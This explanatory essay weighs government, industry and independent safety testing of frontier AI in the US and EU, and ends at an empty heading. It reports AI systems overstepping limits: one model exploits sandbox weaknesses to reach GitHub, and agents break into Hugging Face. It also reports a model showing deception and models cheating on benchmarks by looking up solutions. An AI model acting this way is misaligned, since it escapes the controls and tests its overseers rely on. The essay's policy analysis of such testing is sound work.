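# Who should test AI models for safety: government, industry and independent regimes in the United States and the European Union

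## What it means to test an AI model for safety, and who can do it

Testing an AI model for safety means trying to find out whether the model could do serious harm and whether the protections around it work. The debate over who should do this testing mainly concerns frontier models, which are general-purpose models among the most capable at the time. A few companies, usually called developers, train these models and decide when to release them. Testers check above all whether a model can help with biological and chemical weapons, whether it is skilled at breaking into computers, and whether it acts on its own in ways people struggle to oversee.

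Unlike a brake, a frontier AI model has no short list of functions to test. The same model that drafts a letter may also write malicious code, and its developer learns what it can do largely by trying it out. Much of the disagreement over safety testing therefore starts with the choice of what to test.

### The kinds of check

Evaluation is the broadest term and covers any structured test of what a model can do, tends to do, or can be made to do. Examples include giving a model a web browser's source code and telling it to find a way to break in, or running an experiment with human volunteers.

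A benchmark is an evaluation with a fixed set of tasks and a scoring rule, which lets testers compare models. ExploitBench, for example, consists of 41 known security flaws in V8, a widely used engine for running JavaScript, and scores models on how far they get in turning each flaw into a working attack. Benchmarks are useful when time or expertise is short. However, they cannot meet every objective of testing, according to *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* by NIST, the US standards agency that houses the government's model testers.

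In red-teaming, people or programs try to make a model behave harmfully. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, by the British government's AI Security Institute, describes two ways to do this. An expert can take a particular crime and check whether the model helps with each step, or give the model a loose goal, such as making a lot of money, and watch how far it goes.

Safeguard testing has a narrower target: the protections a developer adds to a model, such as training it to refuse certain requests or filtering its answers. The tester tries to get past them. In one of OpenAI's tests, an automated attacker makes repeated attempts over a long conversation, and the model passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any of them. Testers who want to know the worst a model can do switch the safeguards off instead. The two results can differ widely, and a developer may release a model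 with very dangerous capabilities because its safeguards are strong.

An audit checks whether a developer's practices and claims meet a stated standard. The auditor may never use the model. Suppose a developer has promised in its safety framework (its published rules on which risks it tests for and how it responds to them) to run cyber tests before every release. An auditor would ask for the test records and compare their dates with the release dates.

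Certification goes further, because a recognised body declares that a product meets a standard and others rely on that declaration. A hospital, for example, might buy a certified model without testing it again. Certification of frontier models remains mostly an aspiration. The AI Security Institute judged the science too immature for an outside tester to give confident assurance that a system is safe.

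### From a worry to a decision

The concern that a model could help an unskilled person carry out a cyberattack can't be tested directly. Someone has to turn it into a specific scenario, design tasks based on that scenario, and score the model on them. Someone also has to decide what score is too high and what to do if the model reaches it. Most of these steps are publicly visible in OpenAI's handling of its model GPT-6 Astra in the summer of 2026.

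*Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) is the industry's own account of the method, published by the Frontier Model Forum, whose members include Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In this account, a usable scenario names the attacker, the weakness, the technique, the stages of the attack and the likely damage. The analyst then looks for bottlenecks, the stages at which an attacker without much skill would normally get stuck, because help from a model matters most there.

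The analyst first decides which attackers to worry about. Most developers' frameworks concentrate on attackers with little skill and generally leave out the highly skilled, well-funded groups that could do the greatest harm. The Forum also leaves open whether to count a small amount of help to very many novices or a large amount to one. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) estimates four things for each of nine kinds of attack: how many attackers there are, how often each one tries, how likely an attempt is to succeed, and how much damage a success does. If one simply multiplies the four together, a model that doubles the number of attackers raises the expected damage as much as a model that doubles their success rate, but a scenario about a single novice would miss the extra attackers.

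Next, testers design tasks to stand in for the scenario. The AI Security Institute advises that if the feared attacker is inexperienced, the prompts should resemble a beginner's, and could perhaps be copied from recorded sessions with real beginners. According to *Asymmetry by Design* (2025), a report on giving defenders better access to AI, the institute has also graded cyber tasks by the expertise a person would need to solve them, from technical non-expert up to nation-state. Common formats include the "capture the flag" puzzle, in which the model must find a string of text hidden in a computer system, and the cyber range, a simulated network. Both are artificial, because a puzzle comes with a clear goal, which a real intruder may lack, and a range usually has no defenders.

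The most direct tests use human participants. The British institute commissioned one such trial, described in RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*. Between September 2025 and January 2026, 157 participants attempted cybersecurity challenges, with access to AI randomised to test whether it helped lower-skilled people carry out attacks. It did not help them by a statistically significant amount, and on the harder challenges users almost never succeeded even with AI. Five months after the trial ended, *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) compared people with AI agents, systems that carry out a task themselves. It concluded that the AI of April 2026 had made offensive capabilities much more widely available, even to people with no special expertise. Both the models and the study design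 had changed, so comparing the results cannot show how much each contributed, but a sound negative result can clearly become outdated quickly. A test of whether a chatbot makes beginners better at hacking may also miss the risk from beginners who have an agent do the whole job.

Whoever writes a scoring rule has to decide how much credit, if any, to give for partial progress. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which the company published with the model, describes two benchmarks with different rules. In ExploitBench, each flaw has 16 markers of progress, and the model gets five attempts. If any attempt ends with the model running code of its choice on the target, the flaw scores 16 out of 16. Otherwise, the score is the number of different markers reached, divided by 16. The final figure is the average over all 41 flaws. In ExploitGym, which has 869 challenges, partial progress earns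 nothing. A model that reached eight markers on a flaw but never ran code of its choice would therefore score 50 per cent on it under ExploitBench's rule and zero under ExploitGym's.

Astra scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, but OpenAI did not fully trust the score. In one task, the model failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, then recalled a different published flaw and exploited that instead. OpenAI therefore built a second set of tasks from flaws published after Astra's knowledge cutoff. On these, Astra still ran its own code on the target far more often than the previous model did, and it found and exploited two previously unknown flaws.

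The number of tries and the amount of computing also affect a test's result. The British institute measures how long a task, in human expert time, a model can complete alone. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* quotes the institute's estimate from February 2026 that this length was doubling every 4.7 months, but that figure is for a success rate of 80 per cent and a cap of 2.5 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model processes). An 80 per cent success rate may be the right bar for a company that wants a reliable assistant, but an attacker who can retry easily may need only one success in ten.

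A test score can't determine whether a model should be released until someone has set a threshold for how much dangerous capability is too much. Developers usually define these thresholds in words in their safety frameworks, and their definitions differ. According to the Frontier Model Forum, Amazon's threshold concerns "material uplift" to a moderately skilled person, roughly one with undergraduate knowledge of hacking. Microsoft's "High" level starts from a low-to-medium skilled person. One of Meta's thresholds concerns automated break-ins to a fully patched corporate network, regardless of the attacker's skill. A model that made novices dangerous but could not breach such a network alone might cross Microsoft's threshold but not Meta's. The Forum acknowledges that words such as "significant" and "meaningful" leave the developer to judge, and that nobody yet knows which combination of test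 results should decide whether a model has crossed a threshold.

OpenAI's highest level for cyber risk, "Critical", applies to a model that meets either of two conditions. The first is that it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended, critical real-world systems without human help. The second is that it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a broad goal. Neither condition mentions unskilled people, but the second covers them, since anyone can type a goal. OpenAI had placed its previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, one level lower because it could find flaws and pieces of attacks but could not complete an attack on hardened targets by itself. OpenAI first announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra. By the release on 3 September,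 it believed that Astra had reached that level.

The evidence was mixed. OpenAI's experts had Astra attack a browser and an operating-system kernel, supervising it for safety but giving no hints. After 29 hours it broke into a build of the browser that lacked some of the public version's protections, and it needed 12 more hours to adapt the attack to the official stable release. The kernel took less than 12 hours. Irregular, an outside security firm, ran 226 challenges on real software and hardware, of which Astra solved 86 and the previous model 34. Yet Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. A stricter reader of the same sentence could have said that a browser and a kernel are not "many" systems. OpenAI's reading is still more sensible, because a single success proves that a model can do something, while a failure may only mean that the tester did not bring out the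 model's full ability. Taking precautions when a capability cannot be ruled out also means taking them much earlier than if the capability had to be shown first.

OpenAI strengthened its protections and released Astra even though the model had crossed the company's high-risk threshold. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal group of company leaders called the Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, and the company may deploy a high-risk model once it has "sufficiently minimized" the risks. Other developers have restricted access to powerful models. Google gave Gemini 4 Argon only to a limited group for the time being, according to Digital Journal's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026). *A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap*, an essay on the OECD's website, reports that Anthropic found its model Mythos could detect severe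 flaws in every major browser and operating system, and offered the unreleased model to several organisations so that they could secure their systems.

Murray and colleagues object that developers who work this way measure capability but not risk, so they cannot say how much a safeguard reduces the risk. The objection is fair, but their own remedy is not ready. The cybersecurity experts they consulted gave widely varying estimates for some quantities, and Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on their exact numbers. For now, whether safeguards are sufficient remains a matter of judgement.

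### Five questions to ask of any arrangement

In the Astra case OpenAI made most of these judgements itself, but others could have made any of them, because the work can be divided. *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, by Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues, separates the jobs of developing an evaluation, conducting it, interpreting it and paying for it. Five questions describe almost any testing regime: who does each of these four jobs, and who has the power to act on the result.

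Whoever writes a safety test decides which attackers and harms it considers. For Astra, OpenAI combined public benchmarks with its own, and Irregular supplied three sets of tasks.

Whoever runs a test chooses the tools, the number of attempts and the amount of effort, and these choices determine much of the score. Running a test is hard to separate cleanly from writing it. Thurnherr and colleagues note that a tester may need to know in detail how an evaluation was built in order to interpret its results.

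There is a good argument that developers should pay for testing, as they stand to gain most from the models. But a testing firm that depends on repeat business from developers has a reason to be lenient with them.

The public, a regulator and the developer's own managers may each see a different version of a test's results, sometimes for good reasons. For example, OpenAI withheld the names of the products that Astra had broken into because some of the flaws might still have been unfixed.

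A tester with alarming findings may be able to block a release, only advise the developer, or only publish the findings. Under OpenAI's framework, the company itself decided whether to release a model.

The labels "government", "industry" and "independent" describe who tests a model, not whether the law requires the test, though people often confuse the two questions. Government testing is often voluntary. CAISI, the US government's model-testing centre, works through voluntary agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and xAI. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, relayed reports that the British institute would not get to test new models from OpenAI or Anthropic; for Anthropic it was the second refusal within a month. A law can also require developers to test their own models or hire a private tester, much as company law requires large firms to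 hire private accountants to check their books. Regimes normally mix these roles. For example, a public body might write the tests, a private firm run them, the developer pay for them and a regulator read the results.

There are three main views on how to divide the work of safety testing. Supporters of industry testing argue that developers know their own models best and can test them fastest. Supporters of government testing argue that public bodies answer to the public and can use secret intelligence about attackers. Supporters of independent testing prefer private or non-profit organisations that neither built the model nor gain from its release.

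The disagreement is about whether anyone should trust a developer's report on its own model, whether a tester can stay independent of a developer that pays it, whether outsiders can find the problems that matter, and whether the law should require testing and let a bad result stop a release.

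## The case for letting the industry test itself

Letting a developer judge its own model, as OpenAI largely did with GPT-6 Astra, has serious defenders, though many people find it plainly inadequate. The defenders' case depends on what developers know and own, how fast they can change a test, and whether rival companies can hold one another to common rules. It does not require developers to be unusually virtuous.

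### What developers have that outsiders lack

Most people who can test frontier models well work for the companies that build them. In *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* (Council on Foreign Relations, July 2026), Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy call such people the scarcest resource in testing after access to the models. In *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*, Thomas (2026) says a good AI engineer earns roughly $1 million a year, more than Congress lets civil servants earn. Testing also takes a great deal of computing power, which developers already have.

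Developers can study the whole model for as long as they like, while outsiders, according to Nguyen and colleagues, see a model only when the company lets them, under a non-disclosure agreement and one release at a time. *A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026) reports that an unreleased OpenAI model began getting round its restrictions while the company was trying it out on long, many-step tasks. In one task, the model had conflicting instructions about where to post the results of an experiment, one of which named the code-sharing site GitHub. It was running in a sandbox, an environment with no access to the wider internet, but it spent an hour finding and exploiting weaknesses in the sandbox, reached GitHub and posted the results. OpenAI's existing evaluations had not captured this kind of behaviour, so the company paused the model and built new safeguards. An outside tester who received a finished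 model a few weeks before launch might never have seen this behaviour.

Tests also go out of date faster than legislatures work. In September 2026, House Speaker Mike Johnson said that technical progress had helped make the recommendations of the House's AI task force obsolete, according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024 and rewrote it in 2026, as the Washington Examiner's *Trump’s FINRA for AI sounds odd* recounts. OpenAI, by contrast, built a new set of tasks when it stopped trusting Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench.

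Expertise and speed are of little use if competition pushes every company to cut its tests short. A developer that spends an extra month on testing may lose customers to one that does not. An article in Lawfare calls this a collective action problem and argues that an industry body under federal supervision would solve it, because all competitors would accept the same delay. Congress could impose the delay by statute, but it was deadlocked through the autumn of 2026, whereas companies can sign an agreement as soon as they settle its terms.

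### Self-testing in practice

Self-testing leaves a public record. A developer publishes its safety framework in advance and a system card with each major model. If the card is accurate, anyone can compare the two to check whether the company did what it promised, which gives customers and journalists some leverage over the company.

The companies devised these frameworks themselves. Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Frameworks and Standards*, compared them with international standards for managing risk and found that they match in some places and diverge in others. The AI Security Institute warns in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that progress has outpaced several of the practices developers use to manage risk, especially as risks now appear while a model is still in development. A card published on release day comes too late to address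 those risks. The institute nonetheless wants to contribute to an industry-wide effort on standards and does not seek to mandate requirements.

The companies already have a joint body, the Frontier Model Forum. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in 2023 to advance research, evaluations and benchmarks and to build a public library of solutions, according to Google's announcement, *Frontier Model Forum*. They later set up a fund of more than $10 million for safety research, described in the Forum's *Announcing Chris Meserole as Executive Director and the New AI Safety Fund*. The Forum pools knowledge and publishes guidance but does not police its members.

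The best evidence that self-testing can stop a release came in late September 2026, when OpenAI shelved the planned October release of a model called GPT-6.1 Astra after its own alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) that Saachi Jain, the company's safety chief, said the model fell short of company standards. According to The Wall Street Journal, the problems included more deception and trouble staying within authorised tasks.

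OpenAI made a real sacrifice by giving up a planned launch in a fierce race, but it was short-lived, because a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November, as Zvi Mowshowitz noted in *AI #195* (2026). Only weeks before it shelved the other model, OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra despite believing that it had reached the company's highest level of cyber risk. Both decisions are defensible, because filters and access limits may contain a dangerous skill better than they contain a model that deceives its supervisors. But in each case OpenAI wrote the standard and judged for itself whether the model met it.

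OpenAI is also the most awkward counterexample. During a safety test, a group of its AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and code, according to 李's report for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*. Duball cites New York Times reporting that OpenAI had ignored staff concerns about security months earlier. Company emails showed executives calling for faster testing, which then went ahead without proper security checks. OpenAI had all the advantages that defenders of self-testing cite, but they did not help because the staff who saw the danger could not make the company wait.

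### Hassabis's proposal

A joint body might supply that missing constraint while keeping the industry's knowledge. On 14 July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, called for an American standards body for frontier AI in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. He modelled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the private organisation that regulates US brokerage firms. Thomas had proposed something similar in April, and Google had adopted the FINRA structure in a policy paper in June.

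Under Hassabis's plan, the body would choose benchmarks, and any model that passed set thresholds on them would count as frontier. The rules could cover frontier models from any country, including open models. Weaker models, for instance from start-ups or universities, would be exempt. Industry would provide most of the money, which Hassabis thinks is necessary to attract top technical staff and pay for computing. The board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers.

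At first, companies would voluntarily share their models for review "up to 30 days before release". Hassabis's wording makes 30 days the maximum, although Kahn describes it as the minimum. The body would test for dangerous skills in cybersecurity and biology, and for signs of deception or attempts to bypass safeguards. It would work with federal agencies and the US National Laboratories on national security matters, and would update its tests perhaps every quarter.

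Developers would help write the early tests. Eventually the body would create "held-out" tests, which developers do not see in advance. A company that knows the questions can train its model to answer them, on purpose or by accident, and a high score then proves little. Once the process had proved effective, frontier models would have to pass it before deployment in the United States. Hassabis thinks testing could become compulsory quickly, but he sets no date and does not say who would decide that the process was ready. He adds that the body could coordinate a slowdown among the leading companies if the danger became serious enough.

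The plan attracted an unusual range of supporters. According to Kahn, they included Microsoft's Satya Nadella, and Elon Musk called the plan a good starting point. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser who has generally opposed regulating technology, preferred it to direct government regulation. Hassabis's main rivals had their own plans. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), Dario Amodei of Anthropic favoured a federal agency that could block releases, and Sam Altman of OpenAI favoured a US-led international forum.

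### How FINRA works

FINRA is private, but brokerage firms must join it, pay the fees that fund it, and follow its rules, which have the force of law. A firm that FINRA punishes can appeal to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency that supervises FINRA, and then to a federal court.

The SEC also controls FINRA's rules. As Thomas explains, FINRA drafts them, but they cannot take effect without the government's approval, and the SEC may "abrogate, add to, and delete from" them. The SEC rarely edits a rule, but the possibility that it will gives FINRA a reason to write adequate ones. FINRA's board currently has 10 governors from the industry and 12 public governors, who cannot have a material business relationship with a member firm.

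Supervision was not always this tight. The Cato Institute recounts that FINRA's predecessor and the self-regulating stock exchanges fell short of what the public needed. In 1975 Congress gave the SEC more power to review and change their rules and to enforce the law directly. The model that AI companies now admire therefore includes stronger supervision than the early version, which Congress found inadequate.

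Even the corrected version has many critics. Kahn cites Brad Bennett, a former head of enforcement at FINRA, who thinks its fines are so low that some large firms would rather pay them than pay for compliance. Kahn also cites SLCG Economic Consulting, which examined FINRA's power to label high-risk brokerages "restricted". FINRA labeled no firms in the first year, but SLCG used public information to identify at least 13 that it thought deserved the label.

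### The Standards Authority for Frontier AI

For a few weeks in the summer of 2026, the US government seemed likely to provide the supervisor. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent helped develop a plan for an AI regulator that would report to the SEC, according to Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026). White House officials drafted an executive order. Then, 李 reports, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia spoke out against new AI regulation, and the order stalled. The White House told Google, Anthropic and OpenAI to agree on standards among themselves before the government acted further.

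OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the companies planned to proceed without government oversight and hoped to launch the body by the end of the year or early in 2027. They tentatively called it the Standards Authority for Frontier AI.

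In 李's account of the plan, the Authority's main jobs would be to support third-party testing before release, write rules for how developers report safety and security incidents, spell out how companies should carry out their existing voluntary promises, and accredit independent auditors. The working group had not decided whether the Authority should test models itself. Some members thought that the government's testers at CAISI lacked the resources to keep up and wanted the Authority to run tests too, but nobody had settled how the two bodies would divide the job.

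Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, adds that the plan's enforcement powers were still undefined. The companies were considering well-known people to lead it, including former Secretary of State Condoleezza Rice, but had not yet approached all of them. As of early December 2026, there was no public sign that the Authority had opened, named a chief executive or published a standard.

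Meanwhile, on 29 September, the White House obtained a looser agreement from a larger group. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". They promised independent audits, a board-level committee to review progress, and internal controls to monitor their models' capabilities and behaviour. President Trump called the deal "morally binding" and said that the companies would be "policing each other" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*). Duball notes that the White House announced no means of enforcing it. By signing, Meta and xAI did at least endorse the principle of outside audits, which a body run by three of their competitors could not have achieved by itself.

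### Whether rivals can police one another

Critics fear that the largest companies would capture such a body. It might then be lenient towards its members, as Bennett says of FINRA, or set standards that only rich companies can afford to meet. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, raised the second concern in September when he accused the leading American developers of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety.

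Thomas answers the concern about leniency by arguing that members want their rivals scrutinized. Any given rule costs some companies more than others, so some company will usually gain from enforcing it. This is plausible for a rule about, say, security clearances for staff, but much less so for a rule that delays everybody's releases, because every member gains if the body quietly stops applying it. Besides relying on rivalry, Thomas would give independent governors a majority of two or three seats, have the developers elect the industry's governors instead of giving each company a seat, and require support from both groups for any new independent governor. To reduce the developers' control over the budget, he would fund the body through a levy on companies that sell computing power.

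Hassabis answers the cartel charge by exempting small developers and letting any organisation qualify as a frontier developer by building a good enough model. But established companies have an interest in where that threshold is set, so Thomas would leave the decision to the government supervisor. According to 李, the Authority would set its own threshold.

Antitrust law is a further obstacle. Competitors that agree on when to release their products may be restricting competition illegally, even if their reasons are good. A shared method for scoring tests carries little of this risk, but the slowdown Hassabis has in mind carries a lot. Thomas thinks Congress should create an exception for cooperation on safety. Until it does, he suggests, the president could sponsor a voluntary agreement under the Defense Production Act, which would protect the companies from antitrust liability. Both solutions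 need the government, so a body the companies set up alone would start without either protection.

An industry body also has no authority over companies that don't join. The working group did not expect the first round of evaluations to cover Meta or many developers of open models, though 李 reports that the standards could apply to them later if their models became capable enough. Foreign developers are harder to reach. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, which Kahn describes as almost equal to the best models from OpenAI and Anthropic. A delay that applied only to three American companies would give such a competitor time to catch up.

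Proponents reply that control over the American market would make outsiders comply. Under Thomas's scheme, cloud companies could not offer a foreign model until the body had certified it, and businesses could use only open models that had passed a test and were on a public register. He admits that a determined individual could still obtain an uncertified model, but expects the rules to work better for businesses, which account for most use. These measures also need a statute. Without one, the government could still refuse to buy from developers that ignore the standards, but this would hardly matter to companies that do not want federal contracts.

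The replies to all these objections depend heavily on the public supervisor, which the Authority would not have. In Thomas's design, the supervisor approves the rules and the budget, can veto new board members, hears appeals, and punishes the industry body if it neglects its duties. Most importantly, the supervisor can write a rule when the industry fails to. Thomas warns that without that pressure, an industry body's best strategy is to write one set of rules that meets the minimum and then stop. Members could presumably also leave the Authority whenever a standard became too expensive, whereas a brokerage cannot leave FINRA and stay in business.

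A reasonable argument for doing without a supervisor is that the president can now remove the heads of independent agencies at will, so a supervised body might come under political pressure to favour some companies or punish others. Gadinis (2026), in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, argues that companies already have internal safety systems and need independent standards and audits, not a regulator that the White House controls. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026) goes further, arguing that FINRA itself is unconstitutional because "the presidency can't be privatized". A purely private body would largely avoid that objection because it would exercise no government power, but without that power it could not make anyone obey. Thomas's proposal seems a better answer to political meddling. It would keep the supervisor, limit by statute the subjects on which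 the supervisor can change the rules, and let courts review what it does.

Defenders of the Authority can also say that it is only a beginning. Zuckerberg said much the same of the White House commitment, and Hassabis always intended the voluntary stage to end. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, quoted by Kahn, accepts the practical case for starting with a voluntary scheme but insists on a clear plan for making it compulsory and on independent audits of whether companies meet the standards. The Authority's plan includes accredited auditors, but the Authority has announced no date or condition for making the scheme compulsory, and its founders could not do that without the government.

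### Conditions for a body worth trusting

Nguyen and colleagues think a FINRA-style body could work, but only if its founders get several things right at the start. Companies should commit money and access together for several years, so that they cannot quietly withdraw either one. The access should include models that companies use only internally, which would let outside testers see cases like the model that escaped its sandbox to reach GitHub.

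The body would also need to decide in advance how to handle any secrets it discovered. Unlike a brokerage inspection, a test of a frontier model might produce information that a foreign army would want. Nguyen and colleagues propose three levels of disclosure: public ratings, confidential findings for the developer, and classified details of dangerous capabilities. A small group with security clearances would pass on intelligence about threats so that testers could design better tests, but the government would not write the tests itself.

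They advise the body to approve a company's processes and continuous monitoring instead of declaring a particular model safe, because models change after a test and the science of testing is immature. The body should also state openly that its early results are provisional. Testers need stable careers and conflict-of-interest rules, or the job will become a route to employment with a developer. Allied governments and public-interest groups should have seats from the beginning, because governments in Brussels, London, Seoul and Tokyo will hesitate to accept an American industry's verdict on its own products.

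Nguyen and colleagues' most demanding condition is that no AI company's money should fund the work of defining "safe" and "tested". Developers could still pay for shared testing tools, and independent institutions such as RAND would carry out the evaluations with civil-rights groups. The Authority, as its founders planned it in September, would fail this condition because three developers would set up the body that writes the definitions. Hassabis's original plan, with most of the funding from industry, would probably fail it too. Nguyen and colleagues do not say who should pay instead, and a body without government backing would find that money especially hard to raise.

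## The case for testing by governments

A government can pay for safety tests with taxes instead of developers' money, and it can pass a law requiring developers to cooperate. Its testers can also use secret information that no company has, and voters can remove the people in charge. No government has yet used all these advantages.

### What a government has that others lack

The argument from secrecy is strongest for weapons. To judge whether a model's instructions would produce a working weapon, a tester has to know how to make one, and states classify much of that knowledge. Secrecy matters in a similar way for cyberattacks, because intelligence agencies watch the foreign groups that try to break into power grids and may know which steps those groups still find hard and which new skill in a model would help them. A developer can hire excellent biologists and hackers, but it can't read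 classified intelligence. Even the industry body that Nguyen and colleagues describe would need people with security clearances to supply it.

Government testers also have no launch date to meet, and their pay does not depend on when a model is released. OpenAI's executives, by contrast, pressed for faster testing before the company's agents broke into Hugging Face.

ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) compares AI safety to car safety. The US road-safety agency crashes cars into walls with dummies inside, publishes the data and sets national standards. Buyers don't have to take the manufacturer's word for how a car behaves in a crash, and if the agency does its job badly, they can complain to their representatives in Congress.

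Governments can also compel developers to allow testing. They can make access a condition of selling a model and fine a company that refuses, whereas a private tester can only protest when a developer turns it away.

### The American centre

The US AI Safety Institute grew out of the Biden administration's 2023 executive order on AI and was part of NIST, which has more than 120 years' experience in measurement. In August 2024 the institute signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that would give it access to their major new models before and after release. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, it also planned to work closely with its British counterpart to suggest safety improvements to the two companies.

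In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the U.S. AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI, and narrowed its remit. In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, he complained that people had used national security as a cover for "censorship and regulations". The renamed centre would focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons" and look for hidden backdoors in foreign models. It would also defend American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by other governments. CAISI does not profit when an American model succeeds, but its duty to defend American technology makes it hardly neutral.

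The same remit weakens the argument from secrecy, because it puts CAISI in charge of only unclassified evaluations. The centre has to work with the defence, energy and homeland security departments and the intelligence agencies on anything secret. This cooperation may work well, but the public can't check whether it does.

CAISI signed further agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026, having already renegotiated its two older ones to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI enters security testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI*. In September the president ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" (Giella, 2026, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*). CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI),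 although the old name is still in use, including on its own website. Its remit, as set out in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, is almost identical to the 2025 version apart from the new vocabulary, and its agreements with developers remain voluntary.

CAISI measures the capabilities of American models on versions without system-level safeguards such as filters, and tests the protections on the public versions. It also reads transcripts of its tests to catch models cheating. On Cybench, a set of 40 hacking puzzles, it found that OpenAI's GPT-5 had looked up a solution online in three cases and OpenAI's o3 in one. An automatic scorer would have counted all four as successes.

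The public sees little of what CAISI learns about unreleased American models. The assessments NIST has listed since the centre was renamed cover models from Chinese developers: several DeepSeek models in 2025, then DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM-5.2, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 in 2026. The only pre-release test listed from before the renaming was conducted jointly with the British. The list does not give the total number of tests CAISI has run under its agreements, so outsiders cannot judge how thoroughly the centre uses its access.

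### The British institute

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) is a research organisation within the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. ABC News puts CAISI's allocation at $10 million a year, about one-eighth of AISI's budget, which would make AISI's budget roughly $80 million. In October 2026 the British government promised AISI another £120 million, though HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) doesn't give the period the money covers.

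AISI tracks models' abilities in chemistry and biology, hacking, and working autonomously. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that the best models beat PhD-level experts at writing laboratory protocols and troubleshooting laboratory work. They could finish hour-long software tasks more than 40 per cent of the time, up from less than 5 per cent in late 2023.

In April 2026, for example, AISI tested how well Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview could hack. The model first attempted puzzles that AISI had graded by difficulty. It solved 73 per cent of the expert-level puzzles, none of which any model could solve before April 2025. It then attacked a simulated company network called "The Last Ones". The attack takes 32 steps, from scouting the network to taking it over, and AISI estimates that a human would need 20 hours. Mythos Preview finished it in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on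 average, against 16 for the next best model. It failed to complete a second simulation, "Cooling Tower", which includes industrial equipment. Because it got stuck in the ordinary office part of that network, the test showed little about its skill with industrial machinery.

AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* acknowledges the limits of these results. The simulated networks had no defenders, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access, but couldn't say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones. It also expected the model to score higher with more computing power.

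These results were soon out of date. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reported in May that a newer version of the same model completed "The Last Ones" in 6 of 10 attempts and "Cooling Tower" in 3 of 10. In February, AISI had estimated a doubling time for cyber abilities well below the eight months it gave in November, and the spring's models exceeded even that faster trend, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model*. A well-funded public tester can evidently keep up with frontier models, but only by constantly building harder tests.

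In July the British and American governments jointly tested Moonshot's Kimi K3. They published the results on 23 July, four days before Moonshot's own deadline for releasing the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and let anyone run a copy. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 reached step 17 of "The Last Ones" on average, while the best American models reached step 28.5. It finished the attack once in ten attempts, and its safeguards never stopped it from trying. On ExploitBench it failed to run its own code on the target for any of the 41 flaws, while the strongest models did so for about 20. The results gave defenders some warning of the model's abilities, though neither government could have stopped its release.

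Other countries have similar institutes, and the American government hosted the first meeting of an international network of them in San Francisco. The network, now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science, has published a list of good practices and open questions. Shared methods save each country from inventing its own and make results easier to compare, but membership gives an institute no power over developers.

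### A government test from start to finish

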